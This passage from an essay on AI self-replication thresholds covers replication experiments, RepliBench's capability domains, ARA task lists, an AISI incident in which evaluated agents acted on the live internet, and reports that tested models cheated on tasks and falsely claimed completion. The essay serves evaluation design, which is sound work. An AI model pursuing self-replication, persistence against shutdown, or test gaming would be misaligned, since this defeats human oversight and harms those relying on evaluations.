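Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but they call this a rough estimate, and it assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast also concerns performance in their simplified network. A small model that reached that level would still have to spread using cheap devices that generate a fraction of a token per second, and none of the experiments tested spreading on hardware that slow. The researchers acknowledge this gap, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

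They also left the simulated devices open, so the agent didn't need a login. They therefore describe the results as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. Five trials is also a small sample.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was much harsher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports his complaints that the researchers used their own software to launch the AI programs, explicitly told the programs to spread, and left the target machines open. He concluded that they had engineered the experiment to succeed and that it still "failed to demonstrate the headline". The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, instead took the study as a reminder to watch for capability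 thresholds.

Kurtzer's complaint about the instructions concerns what a model is inclined to do, which a dangerous-capability evaluation deliberately leaves aside. His point about the open machines is fair, but the researchers had already made it, and it affects the network result far more than the hardware result. An agent that gets a model working on an unfamiliar device has shown it can do so, however it got in. He could have pressed harder on the objection that GLM-5.2 never left its server.

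### Whether the notes amount to inheritance

The experiment with notes is the closest thing in the study to evolution. When an agent got stuck while setting up a model, the scaffold started a fresh one and gave it the earlier agent's notes, error messages and record of attempts. Agents in the first generation succeeded 45 per cent of the time and those in later generations 61 to 84 per cent, with no change to the weights. Giving Qwen3.5-9B a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, as an adviser made no measurable difference, which 华尔街见闻 attributes to the small model being unable to ask the right questions.

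An improvement of that size would make a population grow faster. If each attempt takes 28 hours and every copy keeps trying, the population doubles in about 52 hours with a 45 per cent success rate and in about 32 hours with an 84 per cent rate. So notes can affect how many successors a copy leaves, which is one of the conditions for natural selection.

The notes also count as inheritance, since later agents received them and did better. 华尔街见闻 calls the process Lamarckian evolution. "Lamarckian" seems right, but "evolution" is more doubtful, because the scaffold replaced a stuck agent with a new one. The agents therefore didn't multiply, and the improvement didn't come from lines with good notes outcompeting lines with bad ones.

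Outside the laboratory, the missing conditions could appear quite easily. Copies on different devices would encounter different problems and write different notes. Those with more useful notes would make more copies and pass the notes on to them. The population would then meet Maynard Smith's conditions for evolution even though every copy had identical weights, and a developer who checked only the weights would see no change.

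How far such a population could adapt depends on what the notes contain. General lessons, such as how to find out what an unfamiliar machine lacks, could help everywhere, but instructions for installing a program on one brand of television box will be useless on the next brand.

### Evolvable AI and domestication

The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, discussing Gánti's work, described things that can evolve and things that are alive as two overlapping sets. Most organisms are in both. Mules are alive but can't evolve, while viruses and self-copying programs can evolve but aren't alive. On that view, we can ask whether an AI system can evolve without first deciding whether it is alive. Szathmáry has since written about AI directly in *Evolvable AI* (2026), with Müller and Steels.

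Other writers doubt that natural selection describes AI development well. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition would favour selfish traits in AI systems, as it often does in animals. They accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, because developers produce many versions and keep the ones that do well. But they think a process becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent planners direct it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want, which may include obedience and a lack of aggression.

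Maize can no longer spread without farmers, which supports the comparison between AI models and domesticated species. It is quite possible that commercial pressure will make AI models similarly dependent on people, by favouring ones that are useful to customers and easy to switch off. But competition could also reward models that only seem obedient, if buyers can't distinguish them from models that are.

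The disagreement matters less for a replication threshold than for forecasts about AI in general. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, which is the situation a replication threshold covers. Once nobody is choosing which copies to keep, any change that helps a copy avoid being shut down will tend to spread.

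### What to require and what to measure

The best condition for a threshold applies to individual agents: "When something the system relies on stops working, it finds another way to keep running and copying, without human help." A population of identical copies that can do this is hard to get rid of, even if it never evolves. Requiring Darwinian evolution as well would exempt that population and give a developer a reason to delay acting. Evaluators should still measure whether a system could evolve, because a population that improves over time will be harder to contain than its first members.

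Evaluators can test whether a single agent adapts by breaking something in the middle of a run. For instance, if the agent has been using one supplier of computing power, they can close that account without warning and see whether it finds another supplier. The agent's instructions must not mention the change, or the test will measure only whether the agent can follow them.

To test inheritance, evaluators can give three groups of fresh agents the same new task, involving a kind of device that none of the earlier agents had encountered. One group gets notes from the earlier agents, another gets notes of the same length about something irrelevant, and the last gets none. If the group with the earlier agents' notes does clearly better than the other two, the agents are passing on something more general than instructions for a particular device.

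Evaluators can also estimate how quickly selection would change a population without waiting for it to happen. Animal breeders have long used a simple formula for this:

expected gain per generation = *h*² × *S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average, and *h*², the heritability, is the share of that advantage their offspring keep. Evaluators could collect notes from many separate lines of agents, measure each line's success rate on the same tasks, and see how much of the difference between lines remains among their successors. Suppose the lines succeed 60 per cent of the time on average, and the ones that would leave the most copies succeed 70 per cent of the time. If successors keep half of that advantage, the average should rise by 0.5 × 10, or 5 percentage points, in the next generation. If they keep none of it, selection will not raise the average, however much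 the lines differ.

The estimate is reliable for only a few generations. Success can't rise above 100 per cent, and an agent might at any time write a note that changes far more than the average one. Defenders will also respond, so a method that worked on devices last month may no longer work.

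## Turning the definition into tests

Evaluators can't test a condition such as "finds another way to keep running" in every situation it covers, since they can't take away every supplier an agent might depend on. They need tasks that stand in for the condition, and a clear idea of what passing or failing those tasks proves. Astrobiologists planning space missions have a similar problem, because no lander can stay long enough to watch a population evolve.

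### The Ladder of Life Detection

In 2018 a team from NASA's Astrobiology Program published the Ladder of Life Detection, a guide to the evidence that missions could look for. NASA's *Climbing the Ladder to Life Detection* (2018) counts 15 features that might indicate life. The table itself, NASA's *Life Detection Ladder*, groups them into rungs, roughly from the strongest evidence to the easiest measurements:

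1. Darwinian evolution
2. Growth and reproduction
3. Metabolism
4. Molecules and structures that perform a function, such as DNA
5. Possible components of those molecules, such as amino acids
6. Possible by-products of metabolism
7. Textures that microbial communities leave in their surroundings
8. Habitability, meaning liquid water, building blocks and a source of energy

*The Ladder of Life Detection* (Neveu et al., 2018) puts evolution, the central term of the NASA working definition, on its top rung. The paper explains that no mission can test for evolution because scientists have no widely accepted way to measure it and a mission would be too short anyway. Everything a lander can measure is therefore indirect evidence of life.

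The team judges each feature by eight criteria. Four are mainly about taking the measurement: whether the instrument is sensitive enough, whether contamination could produce the same signal, whether scientists can repeat the measurement, and whether conditions at the site would prevent it. The other four are about the feature. It must survive until someone measures it, differ from what non-living processes produce, and fit what scientists know about life. Scientists must also be able to exclude a non-living origin to a stated level of confidence.

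A feature can do well on some criteria and badly on others. DNA would be very hard to explain without life, but a spacecraft could easily have brought it from Earth. NASA says that easier measurements may be harder to interpret. Amino acids, for example, are easier to look for than DNA, but they also form on comets.

People can dispute the order of the rungs, and Neveu and colleagues invite them to change it. Primordial Scoop's *NASA Headquarters Misses the Ball* calls the format clever but objects that many chain molecules other than DNA and RNA might support evolution. Lists that start from known examples often leave out such alternatives.

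The top rung of a ladder for AI replication would be a population spreading outside anyone's control, though nobody should wait to see that happen. Below it would be replication over two generations in an isolated network, then an agent covering its costs in a simulated market, then single skills such as installing a model. Cheap rented computers and freely available weights would be at the bottom, since they only make replication possible.

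But astrobiologists hope to prove that life is present, while evaluators usually want to prove that a model can't replicate, because its developer needs that evidence to release it. A mission that finds no DNA has learned little about whether life is present, since life elsewhere might not use DNA. Evaluators therefore look for tasks that any replicating system could do. The closest equivalent on the Ladder is habitability. A place with no source of energy is very unlikely to have life, though a habitable place may well have none either.

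### Benner's diagram of hazards

The Ladder helps scientists decide whether life is present. Benner drew his diagram of hazards for a different question, whether that life is dangerous. Its three overlapping circles stand for Earth-like biochemistry, self-sustenance and the ability to evolve, and the potential danger is greatest where all three overlap.

Benner's main example is the bacterium that Craig Venter's team made with synthetic DNA, which belongs in all three circles. He still thought the danger was hardly new, because the bacterium was essentially identical to one that already existed. So the diagram identifies candidates for concern, and somebody then has to compare each one with what already exists.

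Evaluators could draw the same diagram for AI, with circles for replication, resource acquisition and adaptation. A system that could copy itself but not acquire resources or adapt would be in only one circle, and it might be hardly dangerous at all, rather than a third as dangerous as a system in all three. Benner also drew arrows to show where research was taking each example. Arrows would be useful for AI too, because next year's model may have an ability that this year's lacks.

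### From a threshold to lists of tasks

In 2023, a researcher on the team that introduced ARA sketched a personal, unofficial way to turn the idea into tests. In this scenario, an agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and scaffold, and some money. It reaches the threshold if it can pay for and create replicas that start with roughly the same resources it had, and if it becomes plausibly hard to shut down. An agent that spends all its money on one copy would not qualify, because the copy would start with none.

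Nobody can safely test in a laboratory whether an agent would escape the police or accumulate billions of dollars. The sketch therefore makes four simplifying assumptions:

1. **Scale:** an agent that can go from one copy to a few can go on to many.
2. **Opposition:** it is enough for the agent to be plausibly resilient, without surviving a real attempt to shut it down.
3. **Change:** the agent has to cope with the sort of changes a year might bring, such as a website closing or a few banks tightening their checks, but not with a transformed internet.
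4. **Circumstances:** where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, evaluators assume that things go well for the agent.

All four assumptions make the threshold easier to reach. Some systems will reach it without being able to do much harm, but few dangerous ones should fall short of it. The assumption about scale is probably the most generous, because a population can run out of paid work or suitable machines long before it becomes large.

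Even with these assumptions, applying the threshold is expensive and takes a lot of judgement. So the sketch adds lists of small, well-specified tasks, which different evaluators could run in the same way.

The first list contains tasks that almost any system capable of ARA should manage. These involve finding information and using online services, setting up and managing its own software, and getting past simple obstacles. The second list contains borderline tasks, which involve making money or acquiring resources, completing some particularly hard technical steps, and adapting to serious difficulties, for instance by training a small model to do something the agent can't. A system capable of ARA might fail any one of these and find another way. The third list contains tasks well beyond the threshold, which are mostly too messy to test.

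"Necessary" is slightly too strong for the first list. A system that couldn't install its own copy might hire somebody to do it, as noted in the sketch. The claim is that every workable route requires similar skills, usually at a higher level than the tasks do. That seems right for most of the tasks. If an agent can't fix a small fault in its own tools even with plenty of time, it is hard to believe it could keep a population running through a year of changes.

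### What a pass and a failure prove

The two lists provide different kinds of evidence. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is capable of ARA, and then give it one task. The pass rates below are illustrative.

| Task | Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Chance of ARA after a pass | Chance of ARA after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 98% | 70% | 13% | 0.7% |
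| Borderline | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The chance after a pass comes from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the chance beforehand, *a* the pass rate of capable systems and *b* that of incapable ones, it is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For the necessary task, this is 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.63), or about 13 per cent. For a failure, the two failure rates replace *a* and *b*.

Failing the necessary task is strong evidence that a system isn't capable of autonomous replication, because capable systems hardly ever fail it. Passing it barely changes the estimated probability that the system is capable, because most incapable systems pass too. Passing the borderline task is a good reason to investigate further, while failing it only halves that probability.

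Adding more necessary tasks improves the chance of finding one that the system can't do. It adds much less evidence that the system is capable, especially if the tasks are similar. An incapable system that passes one installation test will probably pass nine more like it.

The 98 per cent figure also assumes that evaluators gave the system a good scaffold and enough time, and that their software worked. Otherwise a capable system might fail much more often, so a failure would be weaker evidence that the system lacks the ability. A model may also perform below its ability when a task looks like a test.

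### METR's pilot and RepliBench

METR first attempted such tests in a pilot that Kinniment and colleagues published in December 2023. They gave four agents 12 tasks related to ARA, and the agents completed only the easiest, though they made some progress on others. This was reasonable evidence that those agents weren't capable of ARA, but the researchers did not think it ruled out ARA in the next generation of models. The models are long out of date, but the same caution still applies to every result of this kind.

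The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a much larger set of tests in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back to everything that would have to happen first. The accident here is an AI system replicating across the internet, and AISI's researchers divided the necessary capabilities into four domains:

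- **Obtaining weights:** extracting its own weights from a controlled environment.
- **Obtaining resources:** getting money or computing power for new copies.
- **Replicating onto computers:** setting itself up on new machines.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control.

They kept dividing these until they could test each part, which gave 20 families of tasks. The number of individual tasks is 86 in the conference abstract of *RepliBench* and in a caption in AISI's announcement, but 65 in the announcement's main text. The abstract reports on five models and the announcement on seven. One family tests for a second generation by requiring an agent to deploy a copy that can then do the same task.

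The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models could set up rented cloud computers and handle cryptocurrency payments, but they failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up agents that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models couldn't yet perform every component of replication, and expected the identity check to become easier as image generation improved.

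The scores use pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50 per cent when *p* is only 6.7 per cent. Pass@10 is a sensible way to look for the first signs of an ability, but it is a much weaker measure of reliability, which a system needs when it has to complete many steps.

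According to AISI, a model that can't do all of the tasks probably can't replicate, provided that AISI has correctly identified what replication requires. AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes all of them could carry out the whole process.

That proviso matters because a fault tree may show one route as the only route. Passing the identity check gives access to ordinary financial services, but a system that steals its computing power doesn't need those. Failing the check would close off some ways of getting money, but it wouldn't rule out replication. Engineers use "and" in a fault tree to join requirements and "or" to join alternatives. A replicator needs a machine *and* working software, but it can pay for the machine *or* steal it.

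Tests of whether a model can obtain weights have a similar problem, because a thief could supply them. If a model fails these tests, its developer could use the result as evidence that the model won't escape unaided, but not as evidence about what would happen after a leak.

### Later results and an apparent conflict

Scores on these tests rose quickly. In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting themselves up on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought these models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions.

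An average of 60 per cent can describe very different systems. A model that always passed seven of the 11 evaluations and always failed the other four would average 64 per cent, but it couldn't replicate at all if any of those four was necessary. Another model could have the same average by succeeding 64 per cent of the time on each evaluation, and it would sometimes complete the whole process. Neither the average nor its rise is enough to tell which kind of model is being built.

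In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared RepliBench with the earlier experiments at Fudan University. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Both studies did well on the first criterion but received a caution on the other two. The Fudan experiments counted as evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as evidence against it, so the overall verdict was "speculative".

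The two results conflict less than this suggests. The Fudan researchers gave the system access to a second machine and found that it could copy itself there. AISI's researchers also tested whether models could obtain weights, money and lasting access. A model that could copy itself but not do the rest would produce both results. Together, the results show fairly clearly that copying was easier than the other tasks.

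Uuk and colleagues considered only systems available up to mid-2025. They wrote that the gap between doing component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "remains substantial". Since then, Air and colleagues at Palisade have shown models breaking into machines and starting copies that then did the same, and Anthropic's researchers have had a model spread another model through a simulated network. These results close part of the gap, but none of the runs required an agent to earn money or deal with active defenders.

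### From five steps to the whole

Suppose replication takes five steps and an agent succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and it gets one try at each, its chance of completing all five is

0.8⁵ = 0.33, or 33 per cent.

Now suppose it gets three tries at each step. It fails a step only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The chance of completing all five steps is then

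(1 − 0.2³)⁵ = 0.992⁵ = 0.96, or 96 per cent.

The agent is equally skilled in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the consequences of a mistake, which vary between steps. An agent can usually read the error message and start again after a failed installation, but it may not get another try if it sets off an alarm while entering a machine.

| What happens after a mistake | Chance of completing all five steps |
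|---|---|
| One try at every step | 33% |
| Three tries at three steps, one at the other two | 62% |
| Any number of tries, but half of all mistakes end the run | 55% |
| Three tries at every step | 96% |

For each step, evaluators should record how many tries the agent had, how long each took, and whether a failure would have been noticed outside the laboratory, as well as the success rate.

The same arithmetic applies to pass@10. An agent that scored exactly 50 per cent on each of five necessary steps would complete all five about 3 per cent of the time if it had ten attempts at each step. With one attempt at each, it would succeed about once in 740,000 runs.

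All this assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. If the agent fails every step in the same fifth of situations, its chance of completing all five steps with one try each is 80 per cent. If it fails each step in a different fifth, it will never complete all five. Success rates of 80 per cent on separate tasks are therefore compatible with any overall rate from 0 to 80 per cent. Repeated tries don't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

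A partial remedy is to start each test where the agent's own previous step ended. In most component tasks, the agent begins with a tidy machine that the evaluators prepared. In a real run it begins with whatever it left behind, perhaps a half-configured machine and misleading notes. The overall chance is always

P(step 1) × P(step 2 after step 1) × P(step 3 after steps 1 and 2) × …

and this holds whether or not the steps are independent. The rates in it have to come from agents that really reached each step. Evaluators can save the state of those runs and repeat the next step many times from there, which gives them more data on the late steps than full runs would.

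### End-to-end runs and their limits

An end-to-end run avoids most of these calculations, since the agent either completes the process or doesn't. One success shows that the system can do it under the test conditions. A failure is less informative, because an agent with a 33 per cent chance of completing the process would fail five runs in a row 14 per cent of the time. A failure alone also doesn't show which step went wrong. Full runs are better for testing whether a system can combine its abilities, but component tasks are better for finding out which ones it lacks.

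More realistic end-to-end runs are also more dangerous. On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluators had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. They ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. These agents were only trying to solve a security puzzle. An hour's delay could be much more serious if evaluators had told the agents to spread.

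Uuk and colleagues suggest that researchers may never be able to responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. Like the designers of a Mars lander, evaluators therefore have to work without the most convincing evidence. They should isolate the network, simulate the services, and accept some doubt about what a system could do in the real world.

Simulations also make it easier to pass without having the ability. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Some models in RepliBench reported finishing a task when they had done nothing. These false passes are the evaluators' version of contamination, a signal that comes from something other than what they wanted to detect. Instead of relying on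 the agent's final message, evaluators should inspect the new machine to confirm that the copy runs and see whether it can make another.

### Requiring all, any or a score

Once evaluators have results for replication, resource acquisition and adaptation, they need a rule for combining them. They can require all three, treat any one as enough, or use a score.

Suppose each test detects an ability 80 per cent of the time when the system has it, and wrongly gives a pass 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If the errors are independent, three possible rules would trigger action this often:

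| Rule | System with all three abilities | System with two of the three | System with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all three tests | 51% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Pass at least two | 90% | 67% | 3% |
| Pass any one | 99% | 96% | 27% |

Requiring a system to pass all three tests matches the definition most closely, but it misses almost half of the systems that meet the definition, because errors accumulate across the tests as they did across the five steps of replication. Requiring only one pass catches nearly all of those systems, but it also flags more than a quarter of the systems with none of the abilities. Requiring two passes is a compromise, though the middle column shows that it would usually flag a system that lacks one of the abilities. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous the system is without that ability.

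The search for life involves the same choice. *The Grayness of the Origin of Life* (2021) finds no inherent threshold at which chemistry becomes biology. If scientists accept only the least ambiguous cases, they may miss life that is very different from ours or has only just begun. A developer who requires a clear pass on every test may likewise miss an unfamiliar kind of replicator.

Averages can also hide a missing ability when the other scores are high. A system that scores 100, 100 and 0 has about the same average as one that scores 67 on everything. If all three abilities are necessary, the first system can't sustain a population, while the second might. Multiplying the scores as fractions of 100 gives 0 for the first and 0.30 for the second, which better reflects this difference.

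Reporting the scores separately is better still. *Is Life Binary or Gradual?* (2024) describes a "lifeness signature", which records how well something performs each of several functions, with a score of 1 as the threshold for each. It suggests measuring this by analysing how scientists write about the thing in large collections of articles. For AI agents, that method would mostly measure publicity, but the format is useful. Separate scores show which ability is missing and, if evaluators repeat the tests on each new model, how fast it is developing.

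Developers can also use different rules for different decisions. The 2023 sketch treats success at even a few borderline tasks as a reason to investigate more thoroughly, and separately suggests limiting the share of those tasks that any agent built from a developer's models may complete. Under the first idea, passing any one of the three tests could lead to end-to-end runs, which cost more but make fewer assumptions. The developer would restrict the model only if the combined evidence indicated all three abilities. Any workable route to an ability should count, including stealing something the evaluators expected the system to buy.

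## Setting the cut-off and the margin

A developer that reports separate scores for replication, resource acquisition and adaptation still has to choose the score at which it will act. In the 2023 sketch of tests for ARA, the suggested pass rate was 50 per cent. That figure is easy to remember, but nothing special happens to a system when its pass rate rises from 49 to 51 per cent.

Space scientists have also had to choose such numbers, some for recognising life and others for keeping microbes from travelling between planets. The numbers for recognising life have been harder to defend.

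### Counting the steps in a molecule

Assembly theory starts from the idea that complicated objects don't appear in large numbers by accident. According to *Formalising the Pathways to Life Using Assembly Spaces*, the theory's inventors developed a measure of complexity to provide a biological threshold. For molecules, this measure is the molecular assembly index, which is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build the molecule from its chemical bonds, if anything already built can be reused.

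Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, give a simple example, the silicate group, in which one silicon atom is bonded to four oxygen atoms:

1. Join two silicon–oxygen bonds at the silicon, which makes a piece with one silicon and two oxygens.
2. Join two of those pieces at the silicon, which makes the whole group.

The index is therefore 2, although adding the group's four bonds one at a time would take three steps. In general, a molecule with *n* bonds has an index between log₂ *n* and *n* − 1, as Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*. A molecule needs at least 16 bonds to reach an index of 15, and a very repetitive one needs far more.

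In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) proposed an assembly index of about 15 as a sign of life. They simulated 3 million branching trees of possible reactions and calculated how likely undirected chemistry was to follow the easiest route to a given molecule. At an index somewhere between 15 and 20, chance would produce about one such molecule in 10²³, too few for any known instrument to detect.

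The researchers also measured real samples with a mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules and breaks them into fragments. Across more than 100 known molecules, those with a higher index tended to produce a larger number of distinct fragments (correlation 0.89), so the researchers could estimate a molecule's index without identifying it. Only samples that living things had produced scored above about 15. Granite, coal, a meteorite and laboratory imitations of early Earth chemistry scored lower, but so did bay sediment and some Scotch whisky.

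Marshall and colleagues accepted those misses because they wanted a cut-off that lifeless chemistry would never reach, so they started from the highest score that lifeless samples got. This makes sense for anyone who might announce the discovery of alien life. A developer usually has more to fear from missing a dangerous system than from a false alarm, so it should start from the lowest score such a system might get.

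### Minerals that score above 15

Hazen and colleagues looked for lifeless counterexamples among heteropolyanions, which are charged clusters of atoms that form in water and can become part of a mineral crystal. They counted the steps using both methods that assembly theorists had published. The quicker method counts the first bond as a step and can overestimate the total. The exact method starts with a bond already in place and searches for the shortest route.

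| Cluster | Quicker method | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Silicate group | 3 | 2 |
| From vesuvianite, a common mineral | 10 | 8 |
| From vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| From paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| From ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| From ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

Marshall and colleagues used the quicker method to arrive at a boundary of 15. Hazen and colleagues think the equivalent boundary under the exact method is probably 13 or 14. The vanarsite cluster is above the boundary by one method and below it by the other.

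The assembly theorists Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) replied in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* that the threshold of 15 was never meant for minerals. They said it applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, and only when someone has measured the index. Other materials would have other thresholds. They also argued that the theory requires many identical copies, and that the mineral clusters take too many forms in solution for anyone to count such copies. They conceded that more data might shift the threshold, but said they had seen no evidence for changing it.

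In their reply to Walker and colleagues (2024), Hazen and colleagues said that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent too. Some of the minerals grow crystals up to a millimetre across, which suggests at least a billion copies of the cluster in one place. They accepted that minerals might have a different threshold, and noted that none of their clusters reached 25, which some biological molecules greatly exceed. But they argued that a test that works only for organic molecules can't by itself be a test for every kind of life.

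Hazen and colleagues make the stronger case against a universal threshold, though their minerals don't show that 15 fails for organic molecules. Raising the threshold to 25 would exclude every mineral they examined, but it would make the test much less sensitive. The highest index among the 32,603 molecules in the database Rutter and colleagues used was 24.

Rutter and colleagues also tried to translate the threshold into two older measures of complexity. The equivalents of assembly-index cut-offs of 15 to 20 had false-positive rates of 17 to 32 per cent. One molecule found in meteorites has an assembly index of 6, but its score on one of the older measures usually corresponds to an index of about 15.

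A cut-off of "half the tasks" depends on the method of counting in the same way. Suppose an agent passes 9 of 20 tasks, or 45 per cent, and evaluators then add ten easy tasks that it also passes. Its score rises to 19 of 30, or 63 per cent, and it crosses the threshold although its abilities haven't changed. A cut-off therefore needs a fixed set of tasks, a scaffold, a number of attempts and a scoring rule. When the tasks become too easy and evaluators have to replace them, they should run several older systems on both sets and use the results to choose a new cut-off. Even then, two systems with the same score on the old tasks may get different scores on the new ones.

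### Where microbes from Earth could grow

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a voluntary policy on planetary protection, which means keeping spacecraft from contaminating other worlds or bringing something harmful back to Earth. COSPAR (2026) defines a "special region" of Mars as one where organisms from Earth are likely to replicate. The term also covers places with a high potential for living Martian organisms, but nobody has yet identified one on that basis.

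For replication, a place must be no colder than −28°C and, at the same time, have a water activity of at least 0.5. Water activity is the vapour pressure of the water in a material divided by that of pure water at the same temperature, and it indicates how much of the water organisms can use. Both limits include a margin beyond what biologists have observed. Doran and Olson-Francis, in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, list the temperatures that successive reviews recommended.

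| Review | Coldest replication on record | Recommended limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | −15°C | −20°C | 5 degrees |
| 2010 | −15°C | −25°C | 10 degrees |
| 2014 | −18°C | −23°C | 5 degrees |
| 2015, review of the 2014 report | −18°C | −25°C | 7 degrees |
| 2015, COSPAR meeting | −18°C | −28°C | 10 degrees |

The record fell by three degrees and the limit by eight, so most of the change came from experts disagreeing about how cautious to be. In 2006, another committee went further and treated all of Mars as special.

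The limit for water activity stayed at 0.5 while the lowest value on record fell from 0.62 to 0.605 and then, in 2017, to 0.585. The margin was wide enough for those discoveries, but it may not be wide enough for a more recent one. Raghavendra, Zorzano and Martin-Torres (2026), in *Growth of microorganisms in a Martian regolith simulant at reduced water activity*, found DNA evidence of possible replication at about 0.34 in imitation Martian soil. They kept the soil at 30°C and Earth's air pressure, and they don't claim that their result alone should change the limits. If others confirm it, however, microbes can grow well below a limit that already included a margin.

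COSPAR (2024) gave the same two limits without mentioning any margin, and the 2026 version added a sentence saying that both include one. The addition is useful because someone who mistakes −28°C for the coldest temperature at which microbes have grown may add another margin to be safe. Margins could accumulate on an AI threshold in the same way. If the evaluators, the policy staff and the board each in turn halve a proposed cut-off of 40 per cent without telling the others, the company will act at 5 per cent, even though nobody chose that figure.

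For moons and dwarf planets with icy shells, the 2026 policy uses temperature alone. Previously, liquid water caused concern, but some brines stay liquid below −40°C and have too low a water activity for anything to grow. The policy puts the burden of proof on the mission, which gets one of the stricter categories unless its team shows that there is less than a one in 10,000 chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching somewhere warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years.

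### Deciding whether Martian samples are safe

Samples from Mars raise the opposite worry, that something harmful could reach Earth. COSPAR's policy requires an unsterilised sample to undergo either a programme of tests for life and biological hazards or a proven method of sterilisation before anyone distributes any of it. If the container may have failed and nobody can sterilise the sample, the spacecraft must not return to Earth.

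NASA and the European Space Agency asked a team to work out what the tests should be. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, describe the result, a proposed protocol that the agencies are still considering. It defines a biological hazard as a biologically active Martian agent "of organic origin" that could substantially harm any part of Earth's biosphere if it escaped. Scientists would proceed in three steps:

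1. Find out how much the material varies, and calculate how many small portions they need to test.
2. Compare the organic molecules in those portions with the abiotic baseline, meaning what chemistry would produce there without life.
3. If life seems to have contributed something, work out whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or from contamination on Earth.

The team could not find a reliable way to test whether something Martian can reproduce. Most microbes on Earth won't grow in a laboratory, and nobody knows what a Martian one would need. Under the protocol, any sign of life that scientists can't attribute to contamination is therefore enough to keep the sample contained for further study, even without proof of reproduction. Evidence of purely ancient life, however, could allow its release. A statistical model combines the results with what scientists knew beforehand,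 and the agencies can adjust how much risk they will tolerate.

Neither policy needs an agreed definition of life. The limits for special regions concern organisms from Earth, which biologists can grow at different temperatures and count. Under the sample protocol, scientists judge whether lifeless chemistry explains what is in the tube, and they may keep the tube shut if they can't tell. Assembly theorists set themselves a harder task because they wanted one number to separate the products of life from everything else.

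The policies still contain assumptions about life, much as Benner said the NASA working definition does. The protocol could miss a Martian organism that wasn't made of organic molecules. But the assumptions are narrow enough to state and revise.

Developers can copy most of this. They can ask whether a particular system could replicate under stated conditions, compare its results with those of ordinary software in the same test, and hold back any system whose results they can't explain.

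### How little a few runs prove

Even a well-chosen cut-off is hard to apply when evaluators have only a few results. GLM-5.2 reached every device in Zhou and Freeman's simulated network in four of five trials. This gives an estimated success rate of 80 per cent, but quite different true rates could easily have produced the same result.

To find the range, look for the true rates *p* at which such a result would be a surprise. A system would succeed at least four times in five only 2.5 per cent of the time if

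5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025,

which gives a *p* of about 28 per cent. At the other end, it would fail at least once only 2.5 per cent of the time if 1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives just over 99 per cent. Four successes in five are therefore compatible with any rate from about 28 to 99 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If the cut-off is 50 per cent, evaluators can't say which side of it the system is on.

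The analysis is simpler when every run fails. If each run has a probability *p* of success, the chance of no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible value of *p* is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent.

| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A success rate of 1 per cent is enough for growth if each copy makes 240 attempts, as in the earlier example. To show that *R* was below one for such a copy, evaluators would need to rule out any rate above 1 in 240, which takes about 720 runs without a success. They would also have to assume that the real targets were no easier than those in the test.

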